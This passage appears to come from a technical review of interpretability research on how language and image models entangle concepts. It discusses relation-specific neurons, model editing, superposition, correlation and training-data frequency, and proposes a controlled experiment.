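Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation whatever the entity. They studied 12 factual relations from the same dataset in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2:

1. Set aside 50 facts per relation for testing, and turn the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".
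2. Keep the prompts that the model answers correctly, and add four times as many prompts about other relations.
3. Average each MLP neuron's output over all the tokens of a prompt.
4. Rank the neurons by how well this average distinguishes the chosen relation from the others, and keep the top 3,000.

The ranking uses average precision, which is 1 for a neuron whose output is higher on every CEO prompt than on any non-CEO prompt. A neuron with random output would score about 0.2, since one prompt in five is about CEOs. The 3,000 chosen neurons are about 0.4% of the 835,584 MLP neurons that Liu and colleagues counted in the 7B model, and most are in the middle layers.

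If the sets of neurons for two relations were random, they would share about 11 neurons. In the 7B model, the sets for a person's father and mother share 2,053, or about two thirds. This pair is unusual because the two relations also have many of the same people as subjects. The sets for a person's occupation and the position an athlete plays share 297 neurons, about a tenth of each set, even though the relations have almost no people in common. The sets for a company's CEO and its headquarters, which both have companies as subjects, also overlap extensively. So do the sets for a company's CEO and a person's father, which both lead to a person's name.

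The overlaps were different in the 13B model, even though it is from the same family. There, many neurons were shared among relations about location, including the country of a landmark, the headquarters of a company and the constellation of a star.

The method might simply find neurons that respond to the wording of the prompt, since all the CEO prompts contain the word "CEO" and the average covers every token. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against this. Switching off neurons they had found with English prompts also reduced accuracy on most relations in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, whereas a neuron that responds only to an English phrase should have little effect on a German question. One exception was in the 13B model, where switching off the neurons for a landmark's country destroyed accuracy on that relation in English but not in German.

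### What happens when these neurons are switched off

Liu and colleagues set the output of a relation's 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on the 50 facts they had set aside. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, but doing the same to 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the test facts involve new entities, the neurons' effect must not be limited to particular companies or people.

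The effects on other relations were uneven. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on the athlete's position, but the reverse didn't happen, perhaps because the model needs the sport to compute the position. Switching off the neurons for fathers reduced accuracy on mothers. Switching off the neurons for a star's constellation affected accuracy on a landmark's continent, although these two relations are much less closely connected.

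The number of shared neurons poorly predicted these side effects. The CEO and headquarters relations share many neurons, but switching off the CEO neurons slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models. In the 7B model, switching off the neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations improved answers about mothers. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons for one relation can interfere with another. However, each test has only 50 questions, and they report changes relative to the original accuracy. If the model originally answered 15 correctly, one more correct answer would appear as a gain of about 7%. Some of the small gains may therefore be noise.

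The relations also differ in how many neurons they depend on. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after the researchers switched off 50,000. On average, accuracy on other relations stayed stable until 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were off. If researchers compared relations at a fixed number of neurons, they could mistake a widely distributed relation for an isolated one, because switching off a small share of its neurons barely affects accuracy on any relation.

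Liu and colleagues checked whether the neurons act together. Across the 12 relations, the model answered 103 test questions correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but wrongly with 3,000 switched off. When they switched off only the extra 2,000, the model got 25 of these questions wrong. It got the other 78 wrong only when both groups were off.

### Relations and the kinds of thing they connect

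Neurons selected for the relation "is the CEO of" might actually encode companies. To test this, Liu and colleagues used the same method to select neurons for 11 types of subject, such as company, landmark and person. They used prompts with other relations, such as "Lincoln has a", so that the neurons would reflect the type of subject and not the original relation.

Most of the resulting neurons belonged either to a relation or to a type of subject, but not to both. The overlaps were usually between related concepts. In the 13B model, the neurons for companies overlapped with those for CEOs, and the neurons for landmarks with those for a landmark's continent. The neurons for the headquarters relation overlapped with those for cities, the type of answer that relation has. This comparison within one experiment suggests that relations and types of subject mostly use different neurons.

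The result for people is less certain. The neurons for "person" barely overlapped with those for a person's mother in the 13B model, but in the 7B model they overlapped somewhat with the neurons for all the relations about people. Switching off the "person" neurons in the 13B model left accuracy on questions about people roughly unchanged. The method may therefore have missed the neurons that matter for this category, in which case the small overlap is weak evidence that the model keeps the category and the relation apart. Switching off the neurons for superheroes, stars and Pokémon did cause large drops in accuracy, so the method works better for narrower categories.

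The cut-off of 3,000 probably also makes relations and categories look more separate. A neuron that ranks 2,000th for companies and 4,000th for CEOs counts only as a company neuron, although it responds to both.

### Editing a fact through the entity or through the relation

A different sort of evidence comes from model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) edited facts from either the entity's side or the relation's side. If the model stored each fact as a single unit, the two kinds of edit should have the same effect.

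They didn't. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited models gave the new answer. ROME and MEMIT are methods that write new facts into MLP weights.

| Model and method | Edit through relation, entity test | Edit through relation, relation test | Edit through entity, entity test | Edit through entity, relation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.1 |
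| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 24.2 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 31.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 18.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Edits through the entity mostly passed both tests, while edits through the relation passed only the relation test. When the questions were reworded, entity edits scored lower on the relation test, at 74% to 76%.

Wei and colleagues also traced where the model processes the relation. They added noise to the relation's words in 1,207 statements, then restored the original activity of one component at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. The higher MLP layers and the middle and upper attention layers were important. Earlier studies that added noise to the entity instead had found that lower MLP layers were important.

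These findings are consistent with a model that looks up facts at the entity's name and later uses the relation's words to select one of them. An edit at the entity could then change the stored fact, while an edit at the relation would change only which fact is selected.

But we can't conclude much about entanglement from these results. Wei and colleagues don't test whether the edits also changed unrelated facts, so an edit through the relation might have given every country the same new capital. They also give no scores for the unedited models and little detail on how the entity and relation tests differ, so it is hard to judge how impressive a relation score of 91% is.

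### Whether shared maps conflict with specific neurons

Christ and colleagues argue that linear maps aren't specific to relations, while Liu and colleagues argue that some neurons are. Differences in the relations they tested explain much of the disagreement. The maps also looked fairly specific in the original 47 relations, and the strong blocks appeared in a collection built to contain them. Liu and colleagues took their relations from the original dataset, where few share a type of answer. When two of their relations did share a type of subject or answer, they often found many shared neurons.

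The two methods also examine different stages of processing. An LRE tests whether the answer can be read from the subject's representation. Liu and colleagues average neuron activity over the whole question, including the words that state the relation. Both findings would be correct if a model held one shared code for the country associated with an entity and used separate neurons to recognise whether the question is about a landmark or a food.

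The way Liu and colleagues select neurons makes them look more specific to individual relations. They rank each neuron by how well it distinguishes one relation from the rest, so a neuron that responds equally to many relations ranks low and is left out, however important it is.

A country's capital and its largest city would make a good test of whether a model keeps similar relations apart. In France both are Paris, so a single map for "main city of X" would give the right answer for either relation. In Turkey they are Ankara and Istanbul, and in Australia Canberra and Sydney. Researchers could swap the capital feature between Turkey and Australia and check whether the model's answer about the largest city changes. If "Canberra" replaced "Ankara" while "Istanbul" stayed, the model would have separate features for two relations with the same subjects and the same type of answer. If no method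 could find such a swap, a shared "main city" property would better describe what the model encodes.

### Relations stated in the prompt

These experiments all concern facts that the model learned in training. A prompt can also state a new relation, which doesn't necessarily overwrite the old one. Hernandez and colleagues repeated false statements to GPT-J, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete them again. It gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the relation's LRE still recovered that answer from the subject's representation in 54% of cases. A model therefore needs another way to track what the prompt says. It may use binding, which means attaching a matching signal to two things that belong together. If a prompt says that Ann lives in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo, the vectors for "Ann" and "Rome" would carry one signal and those for "Bob" and "Oslo"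 another. Entanglement would then mean that the two signals are too similar, which could lead the model to put Ann in Oslo even if it represents the people and the cities perfectly separately.

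## Whether the kind of concept or the training data explains the differences

An argument that the kind of concept itself affects entanglement needs three premises:

1. Entanglement scores differ between families of concepts.
2. The difference appears under several methods, so no single method produces it.
3. No other variable accounts for the difference.

Scores differ between families, but in RAVEL they differed more within families. It is harder to show that methods agree. All the supervised methods failed on the same pairs of city attributes, but those pairs belong to one family, and the ranking of entity types changed between Llama models.

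Even a stable gap between two families of concepts could have explanations other than the kind of concept. The concepts in one family may occur together more often, appear less often in training, or have more possible values. The researchers may also have picked a layer or a feature size that suits one family better.

### What superposition predicts

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are a good reason to take these alternatives seriously, because nothing in them refers to the kind of concept. Such a network squeezes many features into a few dimensions and then rebuilds each one as

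f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), summed over the other features j,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its direction and bᵢ is an offset. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training looks for the directions that give the smallest error, with more weight on important features. That error depends on how often each feature is active, which features are active together and how important they are. If "mammal" and "written in French" matched on all of these, swapping their labels would leave the best arrangement unchanged.

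Harmful interference falls quickly as features become rarer. Two independent features that are each active on 10% of inputs coincide on 1% of them. If each is active on 1%, they coincide on 0.01%.

Correlation matters because it determines which features should be neighbours. Take the earlier case of five features spaced evenly around a circle, and call them A to E. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81. Give every direction a length of 1 and set every offset to −0.31, which is just enough to silence the neighbours of a single active feature. The network then rebuilds these values:

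| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the neighbours A and B are active together, they raise each other to the correct value. When A and C are active together, they cancel each other out, and the network outputs B even though B is absent. So this arrangement suits data in which A and B often occur together, and fails badly if A and C do. But deliberately increasing A will also increase B.

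If features don't correlate, which ones become neighbours is largely random. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten training runs of the same small model, with six classes in two dimensions, to test whether the same pairs of classes overlap each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 when the inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 with what it calls global correlation. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

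Two concepts in a language model could therefore overlap because of the random starting point of training, rather than the kind of concept or the training data. Llama2-7B is a single training run, so RAVEL's results for it can't rule this out. Results that reappear in several models, such as the difficulty of separating latitude from longitude, are less likely to be due to the starting point.

### When overlap helps the network

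*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because the data's structure makes it natural for features to share a subspace. In its example, the features for a hand game share one subspace, and those for a coin share another that is perpendicular to the first.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real word statistics to look for structural interference. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, then trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress and rebuild these lists. Every feature is the presence of a word, so differences between groups of words can't come from mixing in some other kind of feature.

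The months formed a circle in calendar order because January appears with December and February more often than with August. "Christmas" lay near "December". If a chunk contained "December", the read-out for "Christmas" rose, which helped when the chunk also contained "Christmas". If all twelve months appeared, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. "Beatles" depended on its neighbours even more. The network could hardly rebuild the word alone, but in 81% of the chunks that contained it, the other words improved the result.

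The number of dimensions also changed how much the features overlapped. Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, and kept the features and correlations the same while varying the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

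Months and Roman numerals are both ordered lists, and both showed an ordered pattern in small networks. In larger networks, the representations of the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while the numerals kept their pattern. Prieto and colleagues explain such differences by how often words appear and how they correlate.

Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, favours overlap. If a network gives every word a direction of length 1 and filters out the interference, its squared weights total about 10,000, or 1 per word. If correlations let a network with 1,000 dimensions rebuild the words by a linear projection, the total is only 1,000. Weight decay may have the same effect in large language models, but Prieto and colleagues tested only these small networks and didn't steer any of the features.

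### Raising the correlation while the concepts stay the same

If correlation causes entanglement, two concepts should become more entangled when they occur together more often. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested this with Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. They trained image classifiers on three versions:

- All combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely.
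- Only triangles could be red, but triangles could also have other colours.
- Every red shape was a triangle, and every triangle was red.

They then fitted a direction for each concept in each classifier. The directions for red and triangle showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the cosine between them was almost as high as the cosine between two fits of the same concept. Red is a colour and triangle is a shape in all three versions, so the kind of concept can't explain the increase.

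However, the third version may reveal little about the classifier. If the images used for fitting followed the same rule, the images with something red were exactly the images with a triangle. Both fits then used the same examples, so they would give the same direction in any network, even an untrained one. The second version has a milder form of this problem. Fitting the directions in all three classifiers with one balanced set of images would show how much the classifiers themselves had changed.

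In the second version, the overlap also changed the effect of an intervention. Nicolson and colleagues found that small pushes along the red direction usually raised the score for the class "striped triangles", although color was irrelevant to that class. The classifier correctly identified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so they think it is unlikely that the classifier used red. More likely, the direction they labelled "red" was partly a direction for triangles.

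The Elements experiment is more relevant here, despite the problem with the fitting images, because Nicolson and colleagues retrained the network itself. Mueller and colleagues varied correlation only in the data for their probes and autoencoders.

Erogullari and colleagues studied the natural correlations in photographs of celebrities, without varying them. They fitted directions for 40 labelled attributes and found groups of similar directions that largely matched which attributes occur together. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had similar directions. So did "beard" and "necktie", which both appear mostly in pictures of men. Since a beard is part of a face and a necktie is clothing, similarity here followed co-occurrence across different kinds of concept. When they steered an image generator towards "necktie", some of the example faces also gained a mustache or glasses.

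A more controlled test used two marks with no natural connection. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of people with blond hair and 0.5% of the others. They then put a white box on half of the timestamped pictures and 10% of the rest. The direction they fitted for the timestamp also picked up the box, and removing that direction from the classifier lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

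A second timestamp direction, fitted to be perpendicular to the directions for other concepts, did much less damage. The classifier had evidently kept the concepts distinct enough for a better method to separate them. Correlation is therefore a more convincing explanation for why simple methods mix up concepts than for why no method can separate a pair.

Latitude and longitude are the hardest case to explain by correlation, because their rank correlation is close to zero. But rank correlation can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, all the land at 100° west outside Antarctica is in the northern hemisphere, so knowing a city's longitude can considerably narrow down its latitude.

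Entailment doesn't always prevent separation either, as the separate subspaces for country and continent in GPT-2 small show.

### How often a fact appears in training

The relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues worked well for a country's largest city and badly for a company's CEO. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference arises because some facts appear more often in training. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared near each other in the training text of three models. They compared these counts with how often an edit based on the relation's linear map changed the model's answer.

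In the OLMo models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 when counting only the subject and 0.59 when counting only the answer. The edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

Merullo and colleagues tested eight saved versions of the OLMo models from different points in training to observe the same relation after different amounts of exposure. Relations that passed the threshold early usually had good linear maps early. This makes it less likely that frequent relations just happen to be of a kind that suits linear maps. But nobody changed how often a fact appeared while keeping the rest of training the same, and every relation in the study was factual.

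A model can also recall facts without having a good linear map for them. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

The link from frequency to entanglement is less direct, since these edits can succeed and still have side effects. Frequency may, however, affect how well linear methods can work. In one of Prieto and colleagues' networks, which had 800 dimensions, a linear read-out could recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the non-linear step. If language models are similar, DAS and MDAS would isolate common facts more easily than rare ones, and a family with many rare facts would look more entangled.

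### The number of values, the layer and the size of the feature

Among RAVEL attributes tested in the same layer, those with more values tend to have lower scores. Across all 23 attributes in Llama2-7B, the rank correlation between an attribute's number of values and its overall MDAS score on unseen entities is −0.45. City attributes weaken the pattern because five of the six have over 100 values but still score well, and they are the only ones tested in layer 16. Among the other 17 attributes, all tested in layer 7, the correlation is −0.67. It is −0.78 when verbs are also excluded, so the pattern doesn't depend on verbs.

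Part of this is probably because attributes with few values are easier to guess by chance. Attributes with many values also tend to have fewer entities per value, so the effects of frequency and number of values are hard to separate. The same is true of relations such as a company's CEO, where answers rarely repeat and most company-CEO pairs are probably also rare in the training text.

A concept's effect on a classifier's output can reverse between layers. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' classifiers, moving activations along the direction for "cross" tended to raise the score for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. Probes detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, so the reversal isn't explained by a layer lacking information about them. Comparing two families of concepts in only one layer can therefore favour one by accident, even if the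 layer is the same for both.

Larger features also tend to have more side effects, but researchers can deal with this by reporting results for several sizes.

### Objects and attributes in images

Image models allow a rough comparison of categories with attributes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on representations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They matched the autoencoders' units to human labels for 80 categories of object in everyday scenes, such as cars and giraffes, and for 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill.

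They then used an image editor to change one thing in a picture, such as by removing an umbrella from a street scene or turning a bird's solid breast pattern into a spotted one. Units matched to concepts that the edit had not changed should have stayed on or off as before, but they switched in about 21% of cases for birds and about 12% for objects. All four autoencoder designs showed this gap, and the units also matched the object labels better than the bird labels.

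The two datasets differ in their pictures, autoencoders and edits, which may explain why categories look less entangled than attributes. Changing a pattern replaces one attribute with another, whereas removing an object adds nothing. Klotz and colleagues also reviewed every object edit by hand but only some of the bird edits. They estimate that up to about 10% of the remaining bird edits have errors, so some of the switching may be a correct response to faulty edits.

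How rare a concept is could matter even more. If a group of units is on in a share p of images, its state will differ between two unrelated images 2p(1 − p) of the time, which is 18% if p is 10% and about 6% if p is 3%. Units for rare concepts are almost always off, so they will seem stable even if they are badly entangled. A fair comparison would correct for how often each group of units is on.

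Some mistakes differed between objects and attributes. The four pictures that most strongly activated one unit matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, but one contained no visible ball, which is the sort of error co-occurrence would produce. Units matched to orange upperparts responded to birds with orange *under*parts. They detected the color but not its location, and this sort of failure might be specific to attributes of parts, since each one combines a property with a location. These are single examples, though, and Klotz and colleagues point out that labels for parts are often ambiguous.

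The size of the autoencoder also affected the results. With one design, the match to bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 units, while the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Rare attributes also did badly. For example, none of the four pictures that most activated the units for purple underparts showed a bird with that feature.

Klotz and colleagues report averages over all the bird attributes, not separate scores for color, shape and pattern. Separate scores would test whether the kind of concept matters better than the comparison with objects does, because the pictures and the type of edit would be the same. Researchers would still have to match the attributes for frequency and correlation.

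### Differences that matching the data wouldn't remove

The toy networks receive every feature already computed, whereas a language model has to compute its features. The best argument that the kind of concept explains the differences starts from this contrast, because some concepts need a different sort of computation however often they appear in the data.

Some relations, such as which of two people is taller, depend on facts about both. A model can store a person's height at that person's name, but it can't store there whether the person is taller than someone who hasn't been mentioned yet. A thousand people have a thousand heights but 499,500 pairs to compare. The model has to work out the answer once both people are known, and the answer should change if a new height for either person reverses their order. More training text wouldn't remove that dependence. Such relations may therefore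 be harder to change in isolation than attributes, but not all of the resulting side effects would be entanglement.

Most relations that researchers have tested aren't like this. A company usually has one CEO, so a model can store the name with the company as if it were an attribute. If computation matters, the important difference is between stored and computed facts, and relations can be either.

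Numbers have an order, which a model may need for comparisons. To test whether such a need is enough to shape a representation, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another (for example, Seattle is north-west of Denver). Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than another. The network still learned a linear code for the cities' coordinates. A probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

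The network also relied on this code. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing only those directions lowered it to 22%, about what guessing among four answers would give. Co-occurrence can't explain this structure, so something besides correlations in the training data also shapes representations.

This is evidence that order has a special role, but not that numbers are more entangled. Prieto and colleagues didn't test whether they could change a city's latitude without changing its longitude. Finding the direction between two cities doesn't require comparing a latitude with a population, so the experiment doesn't explain why different quantities should share a code. The months formed a circle from co-occurrence alone, so an ordered pattern doesn't prove that a model uses the order.

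### A matched experiment

Ordinary text doesn't let researchers vary kind, frequency and correlation separately. They could do so by training small language models from scratch on text about 2,000 invented people. Each person would have several concepts from each of five families, and every concept would have eight values:

- **Categories:** which of eight guilds a person belongs to.
- **Unordered attributes:** which of eight colors a person wears.
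- **Ordered attributes:** a rank from one to eight, with some questions about which of two people ranks higher.
- **Stored relations:** who a person's teacher is, out of eight people who have facts of their own.
- **Computed relations:** which of eight greetings two people exchange. Each person would have a hidden number from 0 to 7, and the remainder after dividing the sum by eight would select the greeting. Knowing only one of the two people would then give no clue to the answer.

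Researchers would use interchange interventions to change one concept and measure the effect on another from the same family. The other variables would need the following controls:

| Variable | Control |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Make the values of the two concepts match in 12.5% of cases (chance), 50% and 90% |
| Frequency | State each fact equally often, and repeat the experiment at several frequencies |
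| Answer words | Use invented one-token words, a separate set of eight for each concept |
| Accuracy | Test only models that know nearly all the facts in every family |
| Layer and token | Test all of them and report the best result for each concept as well as the average |
| Feature size | Compare several sizes, with the same choices for every family |
| Strength | Compare side effects at equal success on the target |
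| Luck | Train at least ten models from different random starting points |

Frequency is the one variable that researchers can't match completely. Two thousand people form almost two million pairs, so stating each pair's greeting as often as each person's guild would mean mentioning people far more often in the text about greetings. Matching mentions per person would make each greeting much rarer than each guild. The researchers should run the experiment both ways and trust a difference only if it appears in both.

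If the data explains entanglement, side effects should rise with correlation and be about the same for all five families at each level of correlation. If order or computation matters in its own right, ordered attributes or computed relations should have more side effects than the rest, even when the values match only by chance. Guilds and colors differ almost only in wording here, so a large gap between them would suggest a flaw in the test.

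A follow-up on ordinary text could use OLMo, whose training data is public. With the counting tool that Merullo and colleagues released, researchers could pick pairs of real concepts from different families that are similar in frequency, co-occurrence and number of values. They would need dozens of pairs per family, because the sample size for a claim about kinds of concept is the number of concept pairs, not the number of test questions. RAVEL is too small for this because it has only four to six attributes for each type of entity.
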